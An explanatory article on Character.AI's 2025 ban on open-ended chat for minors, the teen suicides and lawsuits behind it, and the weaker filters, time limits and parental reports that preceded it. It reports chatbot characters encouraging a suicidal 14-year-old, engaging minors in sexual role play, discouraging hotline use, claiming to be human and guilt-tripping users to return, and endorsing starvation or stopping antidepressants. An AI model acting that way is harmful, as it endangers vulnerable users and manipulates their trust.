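# Character.AI's ban on chatbot conversations for users under 18

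## What Character.AI offered and what it closed to minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended conversations with them for users under 18 by 25 November. Two teenagers who had used the app heavily had died by suicide, and their families had sued. Under the ban, teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters.

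### The company and its characters

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character Technologies, the California company that runs Character.AI, in November 2021. Both came from Google, where they had worked on a conversational language model named LaMDA. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, so when it is given a conversation, it writes the next reply. The company released a public test version of Character.AI in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. A phone app followed in May 2023 and was downloaded more than 1.7 million times within a week. By then investors had valued the company at about $1 billion.

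In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and hired back the company's two founders. *Character.AI*, a product review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, puts the licence at $3 billion. Character.AI remained a separate company, and Karandeep Anand was its chief executive when it closed chat to minors.

A character on Character.AI is a chatbot persona, usually written by another user. The creator describes the character from its own point of view, writes the greeting that opens the conversation, and can add sample exchanges to show how the character talks. The creator can keep the character private or publish it for everyone. During a chat, a language model uses the creator's text and the recent conversation to write the character's next reply, and the exchange can continue for as long as the user likes. Users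 can also rate replies from one to four stars, and the ratings affect how that character responds later.

Users can talk to characters by text, voice message or call, and in group chats that mix people with characters, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide for parents from Australia's online-safety regulator. Users who create a character can give it a face and a voice. The public writes the characters, and they vary widely. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions video-game heroes and imitations of Elon Musk. Some characters were ones the company did not want. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. The company took it down after journalists found it.

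The models behind the characters were only partly the company's own. In answers to eSafety covering July to September 2025, which the regulator published in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI reported that about a third of its models were proprietary. Roughly half were commercial models that others had already trained and adapted, and the remaining 15 percent came from open-source communities. The company also reported using people's past conversations, singly and pooled, to adjust its models. So a teenager's chats were raw material for the product as well as a use of it. (eSafety did not test any of these answers independently.)

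Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, in which a user talks freely with a chatbot, with no set task, until the user chooses to stop. Speakeasy, a game the company introduced in January 2025, also involves conversation with a chatbot, but the player tries to get a character to say a target word while avoiding a list of forbidden words, and the game ends when the character says the target word.

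Character.AI usually counts as a companion chatbot, one that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Common Sense Media classifies it this way, saying that such products exist mainly to meet social needs and can keep up a "relationship" over many conversations. The label is a little imprecise because many people used the app to write fiction or play text adventures. The company presented it as entertainment, though it also advertised "AI that feels alive". One user could treat a character as a writing exercise while another confided in the same character, and the software did not separate the two uses.

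### How many users, and how many of them minors

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban, and fewer than 10 percent of them had reported being under 18, according to Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That is fewer than about two million self-reported minors a month.

US account totals suggest a similar share. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that US state attorneys general cited company records in a court notice showing more than 21.6 million US accounts. Képernyőidő's *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (2026), from a Hungarian site about children and screens, reports that self-declared minors had opened more than 2.1 million US accounts by March 2025. If the two totals cover the same period, self-declared minors held just under a tenth of the accounts. One person can open several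 accounts and abandon them, which is how the US total can exceed the number of monthly users worldwide.

All of these figures depend on users giving their real ages. Age assurance is any method of establishing whether a user is old enough, from a typed birthdate to an identity document. eSafety found that in the months before the announcement, none of the four companion services it had questioned, including Character.AI, had robust age assurance. They relied on app-store age ratings, the age users declared at sign-up, or both. A 15-year-old who had entered an adult's birth year was therefore counted as an adult in the company's statistics. The 10 percent figure is better read as a minimum, and nobody outside the company can say how much higher the true share was.

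In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, which gives a count of child users that does not depend on account birthdates. Five percent said they had used Character.AI at some time, or about 125,000 of the around 2.5 million Australians in that age range. It was the most popular of the four companion apps in the survey, followed by Chai at 1 percent. The figure includes children who tried the app only once, so it cannot be compared with monthly user counts. Some of the children may also have been too young to hold an account, since eSafety gives the company's minimum age as 13 and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives 16.

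Character.AI's website had 1.7 million American visitors a month between August and October 2025, according to estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb reported by Sherwood News. Of these visitors, 52 percent were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share. They visited 26 times a month on average and typically stayed 18 minutes, which adds up to nearly eight hours a month. Similarweb does not break out users under 18, and the figures exclude the phone app. The average visitor spent about a quarter of an hour a day on the site, well under the two-hour daily limit that Character.AI first imposed on minors, so the company presumably had much heavier users in mind.

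### What closed and what stayed open

Before the ban, minors who had given their real age used a restricted version of the app. Character.AI told eSafety that this version ran on a model with additional guardrails, filtered out more material on harmful topics and offered fewer characters. It notified users after an hour on the service, and parents could see reports on their child's activity. In November 2025, Character.AI therefore closed the most heavily filtered form of chat. Minors who had posed as adults had been using the ordinary version, and the ban did not affect them until an age check identified them as minors.

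Teenagers could no longer exchange messages with any character, no matter who had created it or how harmless it was. They could still log in, read their old conversations, and make videos, stories and streams featuring the characters.

The main replacement was Stories, a feature the company launched in the same week. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes visual, cinematic tales in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. In TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*, the company calls this "a guided way to create and explore fiction" and says that teenagers can keep engaging with their favourite characters. Unlike open-ended chat, Stories doesn't let them write anything they want, such as how bad their day has been, and get an answer.

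Reports differ on whether minors could still create characters. Ars Technica reported that they would lose the ability to create chatbots as well as talk to them. The Verge's report from the same week, which a page titled *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reproduces, said they could still create them. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a teenager could in principle design a character for a video without being able to chat with it.

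Other accounts overstate the change. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that about 10 percent of users would leave the app, and WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* calls the measure a complete ban on users under 18. The company did not make teenagers leave, and it built Stories in the hope that they would stay, though some may well have left once they could not chat. Adults kept open-ended chat, subject to the new age checks.

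### When it happened

The company announced a single date, 25 November 2025, but it did not close chat everywhere on that day.

- **29 October 2025:** Character.AI announces the ban and starts limiting users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. It says it will lower the limit over the following weeks, as Nolan reports.
- **By 31 October 2025:** Anand explains on Reddit that the age checks will go from country to country over the next few months, beginning with the United States, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site.
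- **24 and 25 November 2025:** Character.AI begins phasing out chat for minors in the United States on the Monday, by TechRadar's dating. TechCrunch reports that from the Tuesday minors can no longer chat with characters at all.
- **25 November 2025:** Only US accounts face the age check, PiunikaWeb finds. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand report that the app works as before.
- **Early 2026:** Character.AI introduces age assurance in Australia and removes chat from its under-18 version there, according to eSafety.
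- **12 October 2026:** The company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in order to sell itself under a court's supervision. Its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), tells them that the app is still running.

Character.AI's removal of chat for minors in late November 2025 is well established for the United States. Elsewhere the date depends on the country, and even official sources can be misleading. The eSafety guide for parents gives the company's announced date, 25 November 2025, without qualification, but the regulator's later findings put the removal for Australian minors in early 2026. The later findings are more reliable because they deal specifically with Australia and draw on the regulator's correspondence with the company.

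Some accounts also date the start of the lockout to March 2026. That is about four months too late for American teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) reported on 29 November 2025 that the company had already begun cutting them off. The most likely origin of the March date is Australia. On 9 March, the last of a set of codes came into force there that require companion chatbots, among other services, to protect children from sexual and other age-inappropriate material. On 23 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies (character.ai) compliance* (2026), eSafety published its findings on Character.AI. Neither was an action by the company. The company's Australian change could conceivably have happened in March too, since eSafety dates it only to "early 2026", but March would then be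 the start of the ban only in Australia, months after it began in the United States.

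## The two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

The two teenagers were Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado, who died in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Florida, who died in February 2024. Setzer's mother sued first, in October 2024, and Peralta's parents sued about eleven months later. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle both cases in January 2026, before either reached trial. Most of what the public knows about the deaths therefore comes from chat records the families recovered and the accusations their lawyers based on them.

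### Juliana Peralta

Peralta used Character.AI for about three months, from August 2023 until her death on 8 November, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lawsuit Alleges Character AI Chatbot Contributed to Death of 13-Year-Old Juliana Peralta*. She talked most with Hero, a character based on a figure from a video game. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes her as an honour-roll student who loved art and who, by her parents' account, was feeling isolated when she began to confide in Hero. In CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*, her parents say she had mild anxiety but was otherwise doing well, and that she grew distant in her last few months. They closely monitored her online activity but had never heard of the app, and her mother, Cynthia Montoya, thought she was texting friends.

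Journalists from the CBS programme 60 Minutes read more than 300 pages of her conversations with Hero. The early ones are about friends and difficult classes. Later she told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal, an average of about four times a week over the three months. Montoya, who has also read the records, told CBS News that Hero answered with pep talks, telling Juliana that it cared about her and would always be there. She also says that her daughter had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 characters and never started any of them. Police who searched Juliana's phone found the app open on a "romantic" conversation.

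Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a legal group that represents the family, announced the Peralta suit on 16 September 2025, along with two others on behalf of teenagers who survived. The parents allege that Hero encouraged Juliana to keep coming back and fostered her dependence, and that the app did nothing effective when she said she was suicidal. Futurism's Tangermann reports a further allegation, that Hero persuaded her it was "better than human friends" and discouraged her from seeking help. If she was already isolated when she began, as the Post reports, this allegation must mean that the app worsened her isolation. The allegation that the app failed to act has firmer support, because Juliana, who was 13, told Hero dozens of times that she felt suicidal, and by her family's account no person ever heard about it.

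Character.AI declined an interview with 60 Minutes. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for the families and said the company had always prioritised safety for all users.

### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer died on 28 February 2024, according to the complaint his mother, Megan Garcia, filed that October (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2024). Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, dates the death to April 2024. The complaint is the better source because it follows his last week day by day. The error may have come from confusion with April 2023, when Setzer started using the app.

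He began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, and continued for ten and a half months. By May or June, Garcia alleges, he had become withdrawn and was spending more and more time alone in his room. He gave up basketball. From August, school staff cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know he used Character.AI and advised less time on social media.

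Most of the characters he talked to came from *Game of Thrones*, and he talked most with one imitating Daenerys Targaryen. The surviving chats include sexualised role play, and Garcia alleges that he had made his age clear. In one conversation the Daenerys character asked whether he had a plan to kill himself, and when he expressed doubts it replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." In another he promised the same character that he would keep living, for its sake. The complaint acknowledges that users could edit a character's replies, that some replies in the screenshots carry an "edited" label, and that Garcia could not see the originals.

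In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character. On 23 February, after he got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He wrote that day that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone and told the character he would come home to it. The chatbot urged him to come as soon as possible, and encouraged him again when he asked about coming right away. He died shortly afterwards.

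### What Garcia's suit claimed

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She filed an amended complaint on 9 November, according to her written testimony to a Senate committee (Garcia, 2025).

The main claims treated the app as a defective product. Under strict product liability, a maker has to pay for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. Garcia's lawyers argued that the defect lay in features that made the software seem like a person. Three dots appeared before a reply, as if someone were typing, and characters stammered or wrote "uhm". When users asked, many characters insisted they were real people. A second product claim was failure to warn. Until about July 2024, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12, and Garcia said she would have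 kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

She also alleged that the company had been negligent and had broken a Florida law against sexual displays to children online. Other claims covered deceptive trade practices, emotional distress and the money and data the company had taken from her son. She accused the company of neither offering help nor telling his parents when he spoke of suicide in his last months.

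Her lawyers focused on the app's design because American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. They argued that the characters' words were the company's own output. The complaint also lists eight changes that would have made the app safer, such as dropping the typing dots, giving clearer warnings and keeping explicit material for adults. None of the eight would have closed chat to minors altogether, as the under-18 ban did a year later.

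### The free-speech defence and the ruling

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence. Its main argument was the First Amendment, which limits the power of American courts to award damages over speech. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, the company argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and that the changes Garcia wanted would interfere with that right. The company's lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," and the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News Service.

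On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At this stage of a case, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The order's statement that Setzer became addicted to the app within a couple of months is an allegation from the complaint, not a finding, and Conway had heard no evidence about it.

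Conway held that the company could invoke its users' free-speech rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to argue for the young men whom a state law barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that the characters' output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and Conway wanted to know how the characters' output was similar. She drew on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

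The ruling left open whether a chatbot's words are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. The complaint about brevity is fair, because the judge asks the defendants for a better argument but says little about what a good one would look like.

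The company had also argued that its app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design, such as the missing age checks or the human mannerisms, but not where it came from ideas expressed in the chats. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

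The distinction between expression and product design would have been hard to maintain at trial. The company could have defended the chatbot's reply about going through with suicide as expression, and Garcia's lawyers could have attributed it to bad design. Both descriptions fit, so a jury would have had to choose between them.

Conway let the negligence claim proceed on the ground that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it. She rejected the narrower argument that the company had taken on responsibility for Setzer as a hospital does for a patient. The claims over failure to warn, deceptive practices and the money and data also survived. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, largely because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and because the conduct was directed at Setzer, not at Garcia.

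Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google's technology and computing power had made the app possible, and that Google's researchers had already reported the dangers of such models. Google has consistently denied responsibility. It told CBS that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models.

After the ruling, Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety and pointed to suicide-prevention resources it had announced the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Those resources came almost eight months after Setzer's death, so they don't show what protection he had.

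### More families, and the settlement

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), with similar claims of a defective product, negligence and deceptive practices. One of the parents later spoke to the Senate under her initials. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), she describes herself as a mother of four whose son is autistic. The family alleges that the boy, then 17, began to harm himself after a character raised the subject unprompted. It also alleges that a character likened his parents' limits on screen time to abuse that might drive someone to murder. Nobody had died in the Texas case, which changes how it can be proved, because a living plaintiff can testify about what the chats did to him and doctors can examine him.

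The other two suits from September 2025 concerned a 15-year-old girl in New York, whom the lawyers call "Nina", and a 13-year-old in Colorado, "T.S." Their families, Garcia, the Peraltas and the two Texas families make six, consistent with CBS's December 2025 count of at least six families suing.

The ban came while these cases were pending. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility like this. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, doubted that the ban would end the existing suits, because changing the product does not undo what has happened.

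On 7 January 2026, ten weeks after the announcement, Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a legal news page on the Peralta case, reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, confirms that Garcia's case was among them, so the settlement covered both families whose children had died. Law360's headline also mentions "violent content" suits, which probably means those brought by the Texas families. The settlement may well have covered "Nina" and "T.S." too, but that is less certain. The parties did not disclose the financial terms.

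### Why the cause of the deaths remains undecided

A settlement is a contract in which the defendants pay or promise something and the plaintiffs drop their claims. The court then closes the case without deciding who was right or why a child died. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make its internal documents public. A family may accept because a trial can take years and still leave them with nothing.

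The ban does not settle the matter either, whatever Bergman meant by taking responsibility. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix their products.

To win at trial, Garcia would have had to show that her son would probably not have died if the company had designed the app properly or warned her about it. She would also have had to show that such a death was foreseeable. The evidence on this is mixed, and some of it never became public.

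The timing supports her case, since by her account the decline began within a month or two of his first use and the diagnoses came more than six months after that. But teenagers who are already becoming unhappy may be more drawn to an app like this, and mood disorders often first appear at about that age. Medical and school records from before April 2023 would help to separate the two explanations, as would the therapist's notes if they record the reasons he gave for his distress. Peralta's parents mention mild anxiety, and her isolation seems to have begun before the chats with Hero. A court would want to know whether either got worse as she used the app more.

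Setzer was also under other pressures. In the last week of his life, he was in trouble at school and had his phone taken away for what was meant to be months. A defence lawyer would have pointed to both. Garcia's answer was that both stemmed from the app, and his journal gives her some support, because he wrote about the character on the day he lost the phone. The journal is good evidence that he was attached to the character, but it is harder to tell from a diary whether the attachment made him suicidal or was something he held on to while he was suicidal for other reasons.

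The last chat is also ambiguous. None of the quoted messages mentions death, and on their own the replies read like a love story. His earlier messages, about a cruel world and getting back to the character so that they could be together, suggest what he meant. They support Garcia's reading of what he wrote, but they don't show that a different reply would have changed what he did. In Peralta's case, the public knows only that the conversation open on her phone was "romantic".

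The company probably had fuller records than the families, including the original text of any edited replies. Pretrial discovery might have revealed these records and whatever staff knew about suicidal messages from minors. The settlement ended Garcia's chance to obtain this evidence through her case.

It is hard to be confident that a link to crisis resources would have saved anyone. In December 2025, when 60 Minutes journalists told a character that the user wanted to die, the app showed a link to mental-health resources, but they dismissed it and went on chatting. (In the United States, people in crisis can call or text 988.) A teenager could have dismissed such a link in 2023. The claim about the failure to warn parents seems stronger, because Setzer's parents took away his phone over trouble at school and would very likely have acted on a warning about suicidal chats, though whether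 that would have been enough is still a guess.

Tests of the app show what it could do, which is relevant to whether it was defective. CBS reported that two researchers from the non-profit Parents Together, posing as children in 2025, logged more than 600 harmful exchanges in 50 hours. Soon after Garcia sued, Dupré and colleagues found characters devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged them from contacting a hotline. But these tests came after both deaths and involved other chats, so they cannot show whether the app contributed to either death. The number of deaths cannot show whether the app raised the risk of suicide, because some of its many teenage users would have died by suicide whatever the app did. That would require comparing users with similar teenagers who did not use it.

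### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders in state court on 8 January 2026, a day after the settlement news. It was the first suit by a US state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman did not name Google as a defendant in the case, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

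The suit relies on Kentucky's consumer data law and other state laws, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* explains. Coleman alleges that the app had no meaningful age checks or effective filters, and that it exposed children to sexual material and content about drugs. His announcement refers to the deaths in Colorado and Florida, but a state enforcing consumer law can generally win by showing that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, without proving why a particular child died. Coleman also claims that the app has tens of thousands of active users in Kentucky, thousands of them under 18 (WKMS, 2026). The company replied that it would continue to defend its technology and its commitment to user safety.

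Much of the original complaint was redacted. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and Horwitz describes its examples, all of which Kentucky dates to 2025. One character allegedly insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starving to lose weight. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had turned aggressive and told them to kill themselves.

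If the transcripts are genuine, the app was still producing such replies a year or more after the two deaths. The email would also show that someone had told the company about them. But it is unclear how the chats came about. Coleman alleges that some of the users were children, but he does not give every user's age, and it is not known whether any of them were using the more heavily filtered version for minors. His accusation that the company had no safety measures is overstated, because that version existed by then, even if it worked badly. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment.

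Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour. That is weak evidence against claims about 2025, because the company had since added crisis tools and restricted minors' chats. The company filed for bankruptcy five days after Coleman made Kentucky's allegations public, before any court had ruled on them.

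## Why the company chose a ban over filters and time limits

The changes that Garcia's lawyers proposed would have left chat open to minors. The company also kept it open for a year after she sued, adding protections in stages. Filters restrict what a character says, time limits protect sleep, schoolwork and friendships, and reports to parents reduce secrecy. None of these directly addresses a teenager's attachment to a character, which Setzer wrote about in his journal.

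### Filters and a separate model for teenagers

On 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate language model for users under 18. A spokesperson called it "more conservative", according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, and the company said the difference would be greatest for romantic content. The model determines which replies are likely, and classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent, block some of the bad ones before the user sees them. The company's rules, which ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* reproduces, say that the teen model has more and stricter classifiers than the adult one.

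The company also screened what users typed, because it believed people often provoked bad replies on purpose. It said it would end the conversations of users who submitted forbidden material. If the app detected a reference to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct the user to a crisis line.

Fiction is harder to filter than homework help. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) notes that the company built its models to create imaginary worlds, where a vampire's threat may be what the user asked for. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, said that models made for entertainment should be "fun to talk to".

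A filter also works best on a message that is harmful on its own. A classifier designed to detect talk of suicide could have let through every quoted message in Setzer's last chat, because only his earlier messages suggested what he meant by "home".

Common Sense Media tested the new protections, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (April 2025) reports that characters refused many prompts from accounts posing as teenagers but still gave testers some sexual and other harmful replies. For some testers, the protections seemed to stop working when they switched from typing to voice. In one voice conversation, a character went along with sexual talk after the tester had said outright that the user was 14. The app transcribed these conversations and saved them in the chat window, so a filter could have checked them. The voice failure looks like an oversight, and the company could probably have fixed it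 without closing chat.

A larger test suggests a problem that would have been harder to fix. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the 50 hours of test chats that CBS reported. Adult researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15, listing the 12-year-old as 13, the minimum age. They spent 15 minutes with each of 50 characters, then talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 that gave original replies. They counted 669 harmful replies, 296 of which involved grooming or sexual exploitation.

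An ordinary teenager might not get harmful replies at that rate, because the researchers chose the characters, dropped the dull ones and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. But they used accounts registered with a minor's birthdate and stated the child's age in every chat, so the filters were missing much of what they were supposed to stop.

The researchers counted another 173 replies as emotional manipulation, such as characters claiming to be human or to feel abandoned while the child was away. A filter for sex, violence and self-harm is not designed to block a character that says it missed someone. Character.AI told Mashable that some of the conversations broke its rules and others did not, and that it had refined some of its classifiers in response. So some of what the researchers counted as harm was allowed under the company's rules, and better enforcement would not have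 removed it.

### Removing characters from teenagers' accounts

In early 2025 the company appeared to block minors from many of its most popular characters. In *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, Dupré describes testing accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17. These accounts could no longer reach characters from *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, or imitations of people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish. An adult account could reach them all, and a teenager could create one by entering a false birthdate.

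The company did not answer Dupré's questions about its reasons. Both lawsuits at the time involved characters imitating celebrities or figures from well-known stories, so the company may have wanted to limit its liability. It may also have thought, plausibly, that teenagers become attached more easily to someone they already admire. However, Juliana Peralta confided in a character from a video game, and it is unclear whether a block on famous names would have covered that character.

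The block on famous names either failed or never covered all of them. In tests that ParentsTogether Action published that September, researchers using child accounts talked to imitations of the actor Timothée Chalamet, the singer Chappell Roan and Rey from *Star Wars*. Any user could publish another copy of a blocked character. When the researchers published one of their own, it went live immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

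### The hour notice and the time limit

The December 2024 measures included a notice after an hour-long session. Adults could adjust it, and the company said minors would have less control, but at first teenagers could dismiss it. Axios reported that the company meant to prevent this "eventually".

ParentsTogether Action's researchers encountered no clear time limit in their 50 hours on the app, but none of their conversations lasted more than an hour, so this is weak evidence about the notice. They found that the app's design discouraged breaks. When they paused, many characters sent messages prompting them to come back, and the researchers, all adults, said they felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended.

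The company set a firm limit only with the ban, when it allowed minors two hours of chat a day and then reduced that to zero. The two-hour limit probably would not have affected most users, since TIME reports that the app's more than 6 million daily users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on it.

A permanent limit of half an hour a day would have been a more serious alternative. It would have left far more of the evening for sleep and friends, and a teenager who used the app for occasional adventures would hardly have noticed. But someone who confided in the same character every night could have continued to do so. The company spent only a few weeks gradually lowering minors' time limit, which was too short to learn whether a low limit would reduce dependence or just lead heavy users to open second accounts.

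### Reports to parents

In December 2024, parents had no clear way to know that their child used Character.AI unless someone told them or they noticed the app. The parents of all three young people in the first two lawsuits said they had not known. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email for parents that the company launched on 25 March 2025. The email listed the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each, but included nothing from the chats.

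A parent received the email only if the teenager switched the feature on and entered the parent's address. ParentsTogether Action found that the sign-up process didn't offer the feature, so teenagers had to look for it themselves, and those hiding their use were the least likely to do that. An optional report would have reached Peralta's parents only if she had chosen to tell them about the app.

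Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, saw some value in the activity reports for parents, because parents could spot heavy use, which is associated with risks to well-being. But parents can't learn from a report listing a character such as Hero and the hours spent chatting that their daughter has said she wants to die. They could learn it from the full chats, but sending those would also expose a teenager who was asking a character about their sexuality or about violence at home. The company could have required a parent's address at sign-up and alerted parents only when a classifier detected talk of suicide. That would have addressed Garcia's complaint about the failure to warn better than anything the company introduced before the ban, though it also depends on children giving their real age.

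### The reasons the company gave

The ban meant the company no longer had to decide which messages were safe, how much chatting was too much or what parents should see. It also took away harmless and useful conversations. And it could not stop teenagers from going elsewhere, as Anand acknowledged in a TechCrunch interview reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

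The company said in its announcement that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement mentioned no lawsuits and cited no safety research by the company. Still, the point about content controls is the best argument for a ban. If a teenager comes to depend on a character that is always available and always agreeable, filtering its language doesn't help, and could even make the dependence worse by removing anything that would put the teenager off.

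Anand also worried that long chats can become unpredictable, which he reminded Mashable that OpenAI had acknowledged after a teenage user's suicide. The problem in such chats is that the filters stop working. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) later found signs of this on Character.AI. Researchers held open-ended conversations with five of the app's most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters, and as the conversations went on, two of the five came to support the user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision. The test came after the ban, so it presumably used adult accounts, but nothing suggests that the tendency depends on the user's age.

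If long conversations wear down the safeguards, the company could end each one after a certain number of messages and start afresh. That would do little about dependence, since the teenager could return to the same character the next day. Only the worry about dependence requires closing chat, and Anand had less evidence for it than for the worry about safeguards. He told Metz of Bloomberg, "We don't know whether they're good or bad," referring to the effects of long chats. He told TIME that the long-term effect "could be unhealthy, or is not fully understood", and pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

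It's reasonable to stop offering children a product when you don't know whether it harms them. But Character.AI knew just as little when it opened the app to children, and by the time of the ban it had three years of conversations it could have studied.

Anand had also sounded far less worried a few months earlier. In July 2025 he told CNN (2025) that his five-year-old daughter chatted with characters after school. In August, when Wired asked about children forming bonds with chatbots, he answered that the app's disclaimers made clear it was entertainment. After the ban he told TIME that his daughter was still an avid user, through his account and under his supervision. He may have thought supervision was enough to make chat safe for her. If so, stronger parental controls deserved a longer trial than the seven months they got.

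He also told Mashable that no backlash would change the decision, but told TIME that the company would bring typed chat back for minors once the technology had improved. Better technology might fix filters that fail in long chats, but it seems less likely to prevent dependence, because a more convincing character is probably easier to depend on.

The ban also affected fewer users than it would have a year earlier. Anand told TechCrunch that the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of the previous protections, and only a small share of the remaining users said they were under 18. WDEF quotes him as saying, "This wasn't a very hard decision".

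### The pressure on the company

Anand told TIME that the timing of the ban had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and stressed that Garcia's predated his arrival in June 2025. But the Peralta family's suit and two others came in September, after he arrived. That same month, ParentsTogether Action published its test results, and Garcia and the Texas mother testified before the Senate.

Also in September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency asked how they made money from users' engagement, developed and approved characters, tested for harm to children before and after release, and enforced their age limits. These questions were awkward for Character Technologies because it still relied on users to give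 their real ages and let anyone publish a character.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the orders. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, although some news reports called the inquiry an investigation. Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* reported that the agency accused nobody of breaking the law and set no timeline. 404 Media reported on a blunter open letter in which 44 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, told chatbot companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

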